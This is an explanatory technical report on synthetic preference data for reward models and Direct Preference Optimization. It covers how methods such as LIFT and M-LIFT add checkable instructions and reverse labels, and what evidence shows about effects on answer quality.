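# Synthetic preference data for reward models and Direct Preference Optimization: how it is built, how it can lower answer quality, and how that is tested

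## Preference data, reward models and Direct Preference Optimization

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can continue a question in many ways, only some of which would help the person asking. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same request. Synthetic preference data are comparisons produced wholly or partly by a program or another language model.

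Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, of which an annotator has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, the prompt might be "How do I boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft?" One response is "Lower it into boiling water, take it out after six minutes and put it in cold water so that the yolk stops cooking." The other is "Boil it for twelve minutes." The annotator chooses the first. The prompt is usually written as x, the chosen response as y_w (for "winning") and the rejected response as y_l (for "losing").

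The label holds very little information. It is the same whether the annotator preferred the first answer because it is right, because it is longer or because it gives a reason. Annotators also disagree. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had two people label the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the comparisons between helpful answers but only 60% of those between summaries.

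### From pairs to scores

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give a prompt and response a single score, r(x, y). Usually it is a language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a number. The pairs themselves contain no scores, only winners, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

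p(y_w beats y_l | x) = exp r(x, y_w) / (exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin, so adding 100 to both scores leaves it unchanged.

To train the reward model, developers adjust it until the formula gives high probability to the choices that annotators actually made. The loss, averaged over all pairs, is

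L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model gives the six-minute answer 2.5 and the twelve-minute answer 1.5. The margin is 1, the formula puts the chance that the first answer wins at σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 (with natural logarithms). Other margins give:

| Margin | Probability that the chosen response wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
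| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The slope of this loss at a margin m is σ(m) − 1, so a pair with a margin of 1 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.27, and a pair with a margin of −1 produces one of 0.73. This weighting is sensible when the labels are right. But if a label is wrong and the reward model already ranks the two responses correctly, the margin is negative, and the mislabelled pair gets more weight than correctly labelled pairs that the model also ranks correctly. Doubtful labels are not rare. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, often disagree with a specialised reward model, though disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

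The classical use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy made before this stage, because the scores are reliable only for text that resembles the reward model's training data.

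### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression π(y | x) is the probability of response y after prompt x under the language model in training, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference model. KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. The problem has an exact solution:

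π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

That is, take the reference model's probability for each response, scale it up or down according to the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that everything sums to 1. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it far too expensive to work out for a real language model. Rafailov and colleagues then turn the equation round and solve it for the reward:

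r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

So any language model, set beside a reference model, implies a reward. A response scores highly if training has made it more probable than it used to be. The second term is still unknown, but it turns out not to matter. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards:

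r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = [β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) + β log Z(x)]

The two β log Z(x) terms cancel. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the six-minute answer by 6 and lowered that of the twelve-minute answer by 4. The margin is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1, so the loss is 0.31, as before. If β log Z(x) were 4, the two rewards would be 4.6 and 3.6, and if it were 400, they would be 400.6 and 399.6. The margin is 1 in both cases. The rise of 6 makes the whole six-minute answer about 400 times as probable, but averaged over its 23 words, this is a factor of only about 1.3 per word.

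Two features of this loss matter for synthetic data. First, it depends only on the gap, so a model that lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected one by 12 gets the same loss as in the example, although the good answer has become less likely. Second, the cancellation requires the same prompt on both sides. With one response and two different prompts, the terms β log Z(x₁) and β log Z(x₂) generally differ and so do not cancel.

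In their own experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF for sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO is also much simpler to run. With DPO, a developer's idea of a good answer enters this stage of training only through the preference pairs, so the pairs deserve more attention.

### Why developers extend their pairs

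One reason to use synthetic preference pairs is that they cost less than human-labelled ones. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30. They divided crowdworker pay of at least $60,000 by the size of one dataset, and the figure covers only labour. When one open model wrote the pairs and another labelled them, each pair cost about 1 cent for helpful answers and 2 cents for summaries. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic pairs of helpful answers.

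They then trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data. On helpfulness, most of the gain from synthetic pairs came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off. Human pairs overtook them only at a budget of $13,000, and for only two of the three models. On summaries, human pairs never caught up. A model judge (a language model used to score or compare responses) decided the results, which could bias them towards data that another model had labelled. However, the judge agreed with each human annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

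The other reason is that the prompts in ordinary preference pairs rarely contain several requirements at once. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, notes that real requests often contain multiple constraints, while most test tasks have one or two. Training data seem to have even fewer. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) found few instructions about length in the preference datasets that developers had released. Even in a popular evaluation set, only 3 of 805 prompts stated a length limit. When they added word limits to the other 802, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded almost half of those limits.

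Developers fill the gap by augmentation, which means making new training pairs out of existing ones or adding synthetic pairs to them. The main ways are these:

- A program adds checkable instructions, whose fulfilment it can verify by itself, to the prompt of an existing pair, as Yuan and colleagues do with word limits.
- If the rejected response meets the added instruction and the chosen one breaks it, the developer swaps the labels, a step known as label reversal.
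- In a prompt comparison, the training example fixes one response and records which of two prompts it fits better.
- *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) adds a new prompt that describes what a rejected response did achieve, so that under this prompt the same response wins.
- A language model writes new material outright, for instance a second response that is better or worse than the first on purpose, as in *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024).
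- *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) begins with a written standard, generates requests to which it might apply, and has one judge that sees the standard and one that doesn't score the responses.

### Semantic quality and compliance

Semantic quality is how well a response answers the request, apart from whether it meets the added instructions. In the egg example, suppose the prompt also says "Answer in at most ten words." The five-word answer "Boil it for twelve minutes" meets the limit, but it would produce a hard yolk. The 23-word answer is correct but too long. Whoever labels this pair has to rank semantic quality against compliance, and a single label can't record that the preferred answer was worse on the other criterion.

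The separation is a bit artificial. Yuan and colleagues argue that the right length depends on whether the answer will be read on a phone, on a laptop or aloud, so someone who asks for ten words may be worse served by 23. The separation is still useful for measurement, because a program can count words but can't check the cooking time.

Two common benchmarks measure compliance. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts with 25 types of checkable instruction. A program marks the responses. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in less than 487 words. The sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876, but the false answer "Thomas Edison, Paris, 1920" would also have met the word limit. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced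 IFBench, which has 300 prompts with 58 new types of instruction. It uses new types because many models had become good at IFEval's 25 without getting much better at unfamiliar ones.

Researchers mostly use model judges to measure answer quality. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 as judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. AlpacaEval 2, the evaluation set with the 805 prompts, uses a judge that compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. This judge is biased toward long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told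 to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Their length-controlled score estimates the judge's preference if both answers were equally long, and it narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

Training can make a model better at following instructions while lowering the quality of its answers. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with rewards only from a program that checked whether responses followed instructions. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They also print an over-trained response to a word problem about flower-shop profits, where the prompt required certain keywords. The response repeats the keywords and never addresses the problem. The training used no preference pairs, so these results are not evidence about augmentation, but they do show that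 a compliance score can be high even when the answer is bad.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning* that synthetic methods for augmenting standard preference datasets "often compromise the model's semantic quality". They mainly suspect the program that adds instructions and then reverses labels, because it can mark the worse answer as the better one. They test reward models on human-labelled pairs held back from training, and DPO models on MT-Bench. They aren't neutral, since they propose a competing method, built partly on prompt comparisons. The losses they report for older methods are mostly small and come from open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The rest of this report examines whether their criticism is right, and for which methods.

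## Adding checkable instructions to existing preference pairs

The method that Sun and colleagues criticise started with length limits. In June 2024, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* introduced Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), which makes new preference pairs about length without collecting new responses or human judgements. *LARFT*, a later paper on a reinforcement learning method, still calls precise length control "a persistent challenge" for language models.

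### One length limit

For each preference pair, LIFT works as follows:

1. A program counts the words in both responses and skips the pair if the counts differ by less than 10.
2. It copies the prompt and adds a loose limit, 10 words above the length of the longer response. Both responses meet this limit, so the label stays as it was.
3. It makes another copy with a tight limit, a random number between the two lengths. Only the shorter response meets this limit, so the shorter response wins. If the annotators preferred the longer one, the program reverses the label.

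Yuan and colleagues then train on the new pairs together with all the originals, so that the model also sees prompts without limits.

Suppose someone asks how to repot a houseplant. The chosen response has 180 words and explains drainage. The rejected response has 120 words and leaves drainage out. The loose limit is 190 words, and the program happens to draw 150 as the tight one. The training data now contain three pairs:

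| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How do I repot a houseplant? | 180-word response | 120-word response |
| Answer the following instruction using 190 words or less. How do I repot a houseplant? | 180-word response | 120-word response |
| Answer the following instruction using 150 words or less. How do I repot a houseplant? | 120-word response | 180-word response |

If the annotators had preferred the 120-word response, it would win in all three rows.

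Without the loose limit, the shorter response would win whenever a prompt mentioned a limit. A model could then learn to prefer short answers whenever it saw the template, whatever the number. In the table, the prompts with limits differ only in that number, so a model can rank both pairs correctly only by comparing it with the length of the responses. Pairs with a shorter winner don't require this comparison, because the same response wins under both limits. So in LIFT, most of the information about what the number means comes from the pairs with reversed labels.

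Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, have the opposite worry about loose limits. They suggest that a model may learn to ignore a limit that both responses meet. Ignoring such a limit is correct for that prompt, since it gives no reason to prefer either response. It becomes a problem only if the model also ignores tight limits.

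LIFT originally used only maximum lengths. Cai and colleagues add minimum lengths ("150 words or more"). With a minimum, the longer response becomes the preferred one, so the label reverses only if the annotators preferred the shorter one. Developers can therefore avoid reversing any labels by using minimum lengths where annotators preferred the longer response and maximum lengths where they preferred the shorter one. The next section discusses whether reversal does harm.

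### How many labels LIFT reverses

Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They used the first exchange of English conversations, taking the top-ranked response as the chosen one and the second-ranked as the rejected one. In 223 pairs, the two responses differed in length by fewer than 10 words. Each of the other 2,977 pairs gave two new pairs, for a total of 5,954.

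According to the paper, 1,083 of these new pairs have reversed labels, which contradicts its own rules. Labels reverse when the chosen response in the original pair is longer, which is the case in 1,894 pairs. The chosen response is shorter in 1,083 pairs, and those never reverse.

| | Figure in the text | Figure from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs | 1,083 | 1,894 |
| Share of the 5,954 new pairs | 18.2% | 31.8% |
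| Share of all 9,154 training pairs | 11.8% | 20.7% |

The two counts are probably right and the sentence about reversal wrong. Yuan and colleagues may instead have swapped the counts, which would make 1,083 correct, but 1,894 out of 3,200 is 59.2%, close to the share in a similar dataset. Cai and colleagues selected pairs from OpenAssistant in the same way, and the chosen response was longer in 59.78% of the pairs in their test set. The conference version of *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, published in November 2025, repeats the sentence. The error doesn't affect the experiments, but a reader who relies on the sentence will think that LIFT reverses little more than half as many labels as it does.

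LIFT also makes the shorter response win more often. The shorter response wins in 36% of the 2,977 original pairs that LIFT uses, but in 4,060 of the 5,954 new pairs, or 68%. These 4,060 are all 2,977 pairs with a tight limit and the 1,083 pairs with a loose limit whose winner was already the shorter response. Adding minimum lengths would bring the share closer to half.

### Several instructions at once

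Sun and colleagues built M-LIFT, an extension of LIFT, to compare their own method with LIFT on multi-instruction prompts. M-LIFT uses functions that each generate one type of checkable instruction, such as a minimum length or a required word. Each function takes one or more responses, each labeled True or False, and returns an instruction that the True responses follow and the False responses break.

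The function that they print as an example produces sentences of the form "Your response should contain at least N words." It looks for a value of N that is no higher than the length of any True response and no lower than the length of any False response, and picks a random number in that range. For the houseplant pair, there are three cases of interest:

- The 180-word response is True and the 120-word response is False. The function picks a number from 120 to 180, such as 150.
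- Both responses are True. Any number up to 120 will do.
- The 180-word response is False and the 120-word response is True. No minimum length can separate them in this direction, so the function returns an empty string. (A function for maximum lengths could do it.)

M-LIFT selects several functions at random, adds their instructions to the prompt and makes two new pairs from each original pair. In each new pair, one response meets every added instruction and the other breaks at least one. The originally chosen response meets them all in the agreeing pair, where M-LIFT keeps the labels. The originally rejected response meets them all in the reversed pair, where M-LIFT swaps the labels.

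Suppose that the 180-word response mentions drainage and has no bullet points, that the 120-word response has four bullet points, and that both use the word "roots" twice. A prompt with three added instructions for the agreeing pair could be: "How do I repot a houseplant? Your response should contain at least 150 words. Use the word 'drainage'. Use the word 'roots' at least twice." For the reversed pair, the program needs instructions that suit the other response:

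| Pair | Added instruction | 180-word response | 120-word response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | At least 150 words | meets | breaks |
| Agreeing | Use the word "drainage" | meets | breaks |
| Agreeing | Use the word "roots" at least twice | meets | meets |
| Reversed | At most 150 words | breaks | meets |
| Reversed | Exactly four bullet points | breaks | meets |
| Reversed | Use the word "roots" at least twice | meets | meets |

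In the reversed pair, the response that leaves out drainage wins, though it is still the worse guide to repotting a plant.

M-LIFT differs from LIFT in more than the number of instructions. Its training set has equal numbers of original, agreeing and reversed pairs, so a third of all labels are reversed, compared with about a fifth in LIFT. M-LIFT also has no counterpart to LIFT's loose limit. In every new M-LIFT pair, the winner meets all the added instructions and the loser doesn't, so a model can pick the winner from compliance alone. In half of LIFT's new pairs, both responses comply, and the human judgement of their quality determines the winner. Sun and colleagues based their criticism on tests of M-LIFT, not the original LIFT. If M-LIFT lowers semantic quality, LIFT may do so to a smaller degree because of these differences.

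### Mistakes in limits and checks

The tight limit in LIFT can equal the length of the longer response, because the program draws it from a range that includes both ends. In the houseplant example, the limit could be 180 words. The 180-word response would meet that limit, as Cai and colleagues assume in one of their own tests, but LIFT would still mark it as the loser. That label is wrong because both responses comply and the worse one wins. If every whole number is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 61 for this pair and 1 in 11 for a pair whose lengths differ by only 10 words.

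Sun and colleagues' function has the same fault at the other end of its range. Asked for a minimum length that the 120-word response breaks, it can return "at least 120 words", which that response meets. Excluding the endpoint fixes both cases. With a limit of 179 words, the reversed label is technically correct, but the better answer loses for being one word too long, which many users wouldn't mind. A developer could avoid such cases by keeping the limit some distance from both lengths.

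An empty string can also cause a wrong label. In Sun and colleagues' pseudocode for their method, the program adds whatever the function returns and does not discard failed attempts. If the failed instruction was the only one meant to separate the two responses, nothing in the prompt justifies the label. Sun and colleagues require finished M-LIFT pairs to fit one of the two patterns, so they may have filtered out such cases. The safest approach is to check both responses against the complete prompt before using the pair, which takes a program almost no time.

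Word counts depend on how a program splits text. Yuan and colleagues use NLTK, a standard language-processing library, and leave out punctuation marks. NLTK splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", so it counts seven words in "Don't boil it for twelve minutes" instead of six. Testing won't reveal the difference if the same program counts words in training and testing, but a user who checks the count in a word processor might notice it. Formatting can also mislead a checker, so Pyatkin and colleagues compute an additional, lenient score for IFBench after removing first or last lines and some font markings.

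The risk grows when a language model writes the checks. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a model write a separate checking function and six test cases for each instruction. They keep a function if it runs and gets more than 80% of the cases right, meaning at least five of the six. If three functions each made the right decision five times out of six, independently, all three would be right only 58% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because the kept functions may do better than the minimum and a model may also have got the test cases wrong. Still, hand-written checks are worth the effort for common instructions.

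### Instructions that contradict each other or the task

LIFT and M-LIFT add instructions to existing responses. One advantage is that the instructions can't contradict one another, because the winning response meets all of them.

The added instruction can still contradict the original prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for a 300-word essay while the added instruction says "Answer the following instruction using 150 words or less." Yuan and colleagues excluded prompts that already contained a length limit when building their test set, but they describe no such step for the training data.

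Developers who write the instructions before collecting responses have to check for contradictions themselves. *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, includes conflicts within one type, such as two incompatible lengths, and conflicts between types, such as a required phrase that doesn't fit the required style. Pyatkin and colleagues keep a dictionary of instructions that can't be combined. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), a language model adds the instructions. It can propose its own types or pick from a list that the developers designed to avoid obvious conflicts. Both approaches can miss contradictions. For example, a dictionary of conflicting pairs would miss the conflict between "write three paragraphs", "use at least 60 words in each paragraph" and "use at most 150 words in total", because any two of these are compatible but all three together are impossible.

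An instruction can also conflict with the task itself, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. People checked that each instruction in their benchmark suited its prompt. When building the training data, however, Pyatkin and colleagues combined prompts and instructions at random and used the dictionary only to keep the instructions from contradicting each other.

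Sun and colleagues give an example in which this kind of tension affects the answer. The prompt asks for a limerick about a woman named Sarah, with at least six highlighted sections and her name only once. The model trained with their own method wrote six lines, although limericks have five, and highlighted each one. They count this as meeting all the instructions. The M-LIFT model wrote five highlighted lines and used the name twice, so it failed two checks. A model could have kept to five lines by highlighting single words, but no check covered the form of the poem. If these two poems were a training pair, a program using these checks would choose the six-line poem even though it isn't a limerick.

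Writing the instructions first also makes it harder to find responses that comply. For *Tulu 3* (2024), a family of open models, the developers added checkable instructions to existing prompts, had language models write responses and used a model judge to choose between them. A program checked more than 66,000 of the chosen responses and found that only about 26,000 met the instructions, so wrong labels were common. Training on only the pairs that passed, along with the usual data, raised the IFEval score by only about one point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks. The developers used unchecked pairs in the final mix for their 8-billion-parameter model.

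Pyatkin and colleagues instead used the checks to choose the preferred response. They wrote prompts with up to five instructions, collected responses from five models, and paired a response that met every instruction with one that broke at least one. The best model met all the instructions in 26% of cases, and the worst in 6%. These low success rates skewed the data towards easy prompts. Of the fully correct responses, 54% answered a prompt with one instruction and only 2% answered a prompt with five. M-LIFT avoids this skew because its functions fit the instructions to the responses. However, this makes the instructions depend on what the responses happen to contain, and they may be ones no user would think of.

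### Wording, numbers and proportions

LIFT always states the limit in the same words, so a model may learn to respond to that sentence rather than to length limits in general. Yuan and colleagues tested models on 22 IFEval prompts that set a maximum number of words in other phrasings. An 8-billion-parameter base model exceeded the limit in 63.6% of cases after ordinary DPO and in 16.7% after LIFT. For an instruction-tuned version, the figures were 31.8% and 25.8%, a difference of little more than one prompt. Some of the skill therefore carries over to new wording, but 22 prompts are too few to say how much. Varying LIFT's template would take very little extra work.

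The range of numbers also matters. LIFT takes its limits from the lengths of existing responses, so most are between 50 and 300 words, and very short limits are rare. Pyatkin and colleagues tested the effect of such gaps by training an 8-billion-parameter model on, for example, limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing it on limits of 1 to 20. It did worse than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

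They also found that training with up to five or six instructions per prompt gave better results than stopping at three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. These experiments used reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about preference pairs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe that also uses reinforcement learning, similarly has a teacher model expand single instructions into prompts with two to six instructions.

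There is less evidence on how many augmented pairs to mix with the originals. LIFT has about 1.9 new pairs for each original, and M-LIFT has 2. Both ratios follow from how the methods build their pairs, and neither group of researchers compares its ratio with others. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), an automated system for training models, arrived at a similar mix in one run, with about 23,400 checked synthetic examples and 13,000 replay examples, though these were not preference pairs. A developer worried about semantic quality could start with fewer augmented pairs and add more only while scores on ordinary prompts do not fall. For M-LIFT, using one new pair for every two originals would reduce the share of reversed labels from a third to a sixth, if half of the new pairs were still reversed.

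## When reversing a label distorts what the model learns

Sun and colleagues object to reversing labels because the reversed labels contradict the annotators. They write that methods like LIFT "may invert semantic preferences and degrade model performance".

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* defends its reversed pairs on the grounds that a preference depends on the prompt. In the houseplant example, the 180-word answer can be better when the prompt only asks how to repot a plant, and the 120-word answer can be better when it also sets a 150-word limit. Reward models and DPO both take the prompt into account, so they can represent both preferences at once.

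This shows that the labels are consistent, but a model trained on them may still learn the wrong rule if it ignores the added instruction.

### A model with two weights

A small model shows when each side is right. It is only an illustration and comes from none of the papers. Suppose that a reward model's score has two parts: w points for being the better guide to repotting, and c points for meeting the added instructions. The model "reads" an instruction if its score depends on whether the response meets it. M-LIFT's three pairs then have these margins:

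| Pair | Chosen response | Margin if the model reads the instruction | Margin if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 words | w | w |
| Agreeing | 180 words | w + c | w |
| Reversed | 120 words | c − w | −w |

If the model reads the instruction, any weights with c > w > 0 rank all three pairs correctly. With w = 2 and c = 4, the margins are 2, 6 and 2. When the prompt has no added instruction, the better answer keeps its full advantage, so the reversed pair does no harm.

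If the model ignores the instruction, it gives the two responses the same scores in all three pairs. Two labels favour the long answer and one favours the short answer. If the long answer scores w higher than the short one, the total loss is −2 log σ(w) − log σ(−w). This is lowest when 2(1 − σ(w)) = σ(w), which gives σ(w) = 2/3 and w = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Further training won't raise w above this value, whereas without the reversed pair it could keep growing.

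Even then, the model ranks the better answer first. But with a margin of 0.69, other errors can more easily reverse the ranking, and in RLHF a smaller difference in reward changes the language model less under the same penalty. DPO has the same limit. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step raises the likelihood of a response only if the response wins more often than the model implies. Once the model implies that the long answer wins 2/3 of the time, training on these pairs stops favouring it.

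Real models probably read some instructions and miss others. Let u be the share of these sets of three pairs in which the model misses the instructions. In the rest, a large c takes care of the agreeing and reversed pairs, and only the original pair still affects w. That leaves 1 + u labels in favour of the better answer for every u against it, so w = ln((1 + u) / u):

| Share of instructions missed | Highest quality margin | Probability that the better answer wins |
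|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The harm should therefore grow as the model misses more instructions and as the share of reversed pairs rises. If a share η of the labels is reversed and the model misses every instruction, the ceiling is ln((1 − η) / η), which is 1.61 when one pair in six is reversed and zero when half are.

Reversing a label should also distort what the model learns more when the two responses differ greatly in quality. Suppose c is 2 at some point in training. If the responses in a reversed pair differ in quality by 1 point, the margin is 1 and the gradient has a magnitude of 0.27. If they differ by 3 points, the margin is −1 and the magnitude is 0.73. Training can reduce this loss by giving compliance more weight or quality less, and it may well do both.

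LIFT differs slightly because it reverses a label only when annotators preferred the longer response. A model that ignored the limits would get two labels against one for those pairs and three against none for pairs with a shorter winner, so it would learn to prefer short answers in general. The results in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* don't fit this. Compared with ordinary DPO, on prompts without added limits, LIFT shortened the average answers of two 8-billion-parameter models, from 188 to 158 words and from 308 to 285, but lengthened those of two 70-billion-parameter models, from 211 to 220 and from 218 to 242.

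### Do models read the added instructions?

Models trained with LIFT seem to adjust to the length limits in prompts. Yuan and colleagues cut the limits in their test prompts to as little as a tenth of the original. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with LIFT exceeded fewer than 10% of them, while the same model trained with ordinary DPO exceeded almost all of the shortest ones.

M-LIFT uses many types of instruction, and its reward models detect them less reliably. Sun and colleagues tested whether each reward model, given one response and two prompts, gave the higher score to the prompt that the response fitted better. M-LIFT models were right 77% to 83% of the time and ordinary reward models 64% to 69%, compared with 50% by chance. If the M-LIFT models made mistakes only when they failed to detect an instruction and chose at random, they failed to detect 34% to 46% of instructions, and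 the ceiling on the quality margin would be between 1.2 and 1.4. This is a very rough estimate, partly because M-LIFT doesn't train on comparisons between prompts.

The smallest of the three M-LIFT models, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the worst at reading the instructions, but its ability to recognise good answers didn't decline the most. This is weak evidence against the prediction about missed instructions, because the declines were small and there were only three models.

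*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test of the reply. The team had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses, along with two contexts for each pair that reverse which response is preferred. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response is preferred if the reader wants nutritional facts and history, and the second if the reader wants the effect on the food industry. Because each response is preferred in one of the two contexts, a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance.

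They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples from these data and from UltraFeedback. On new prompts, its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.5% when the context was a short criterion, and from 74.9% to 96.2% when it was a longer description of the situation. Its accuracy on ordinary preferences, without any context, barely changed:

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
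| HHH (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| RewardBench | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.6% | 77.2% |

So reversal by itself doesn't damage a reward model, even when it affects half of the context-dependent pairs. But this result doesn't cover reversed pairs in which the label favors a clearly worse answer, because Pitis and colleagues required both responses to be high quality.

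Another of their experiments comes closer to that case. They told the reward models that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. Without this instruction, the trained model agreed with 77% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena. With it, agreement dropped to 52%, while perfect reversal would have given about 23%. On another test set, agreement dropped from 91% to 29%, while perfect reversal would have given 9%. The model was much worse at reversing its ranking when this meant preferring a bad answer. This fits the prediction about quality differences, though the instruction was also unlike anything in the model's training data.

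Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, reversed preferences in DPO differently, by also changing the instructions. Suppose one response meets four of six instructions and another meets three, including the two that the first one breaks. If the first is preferred because it meets more instructions, its label counts against the two it breaks. The researchers therefore replaced every instruction that the winner breaks with its opposite, so that "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". They then did the same with the other response as the winner, so each response wins once and loses once.

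This did little damage to general ability. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K before training and 88.1% after, and its scores for coding and general answers in Chinese hardly changed. Ordinary DPO lowered the mathematics score to 84.3%. A 70-billion-parameter model lost about two points on coding with either method. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so large differences in quality were probably rare here as well.

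Huang and colleagues also found that training works better when the two responses in a pair differ on several instructions. They trained one model on 5,000 pairs that differed on at least three instructions, and a second on another 5,000 that differed on only one. The first model met 83.2% of the instructions in a test and the second met 80.9%. Their explanation is that a single mistake in checking compliance is less likely to put the wrong response first when the difference is large.

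### Wrong labels as a worst case

If a model uses none of the instructions, reversed labels affect it the same way wrong labels do, so experiments with deliberately flipped labels show roughly how bad the harm could get. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generalize the 2/3 result by proving that when a share η of labels is flipped, the model's probability for the better response converges to 1 − η. They confirmed this in simulations with 20% and 40% of labels flipped.

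They also flipped labels in a public dataset of conversations and trained small models on it. GPT-5 compared the resulting answers with those of the model before preference training. To test a reward model, they had it pick the best of 20 answers. The figures are win rates:

| Trained model | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 3 billion parameters | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
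| Reward model, 1.7 billion parameters | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| DPO, 3 billion parameters | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, 1.7 billion parameters | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), DPO's win rate on the same kind of data fell only from 84.5% to 79.6% when 40% of the labels were flipped, averaged over ten runs. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that the share of held-out pairs a DPO model ranks correctly fell from 63.6% to 55.2%. Performance also falls faster as the noise rate rises. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered performance by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was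 above 40%.

M-LIFT reverses a third of its labels, just below the range where performance drops steeply. If its models ignored the instructions entirely, they might lose anywhere from a few points to nearly 20. The real loss should be smaller, because the models take many of the instructions into account and M-LIFT keeps all the original examples. In M-LIFT, each pair of responses has two labels in the original direction and one against it, whereas random flipping leaves some pairs with only a wrong label.

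I know of no test that varies the share of reversed pairs in M-LIFT itself.

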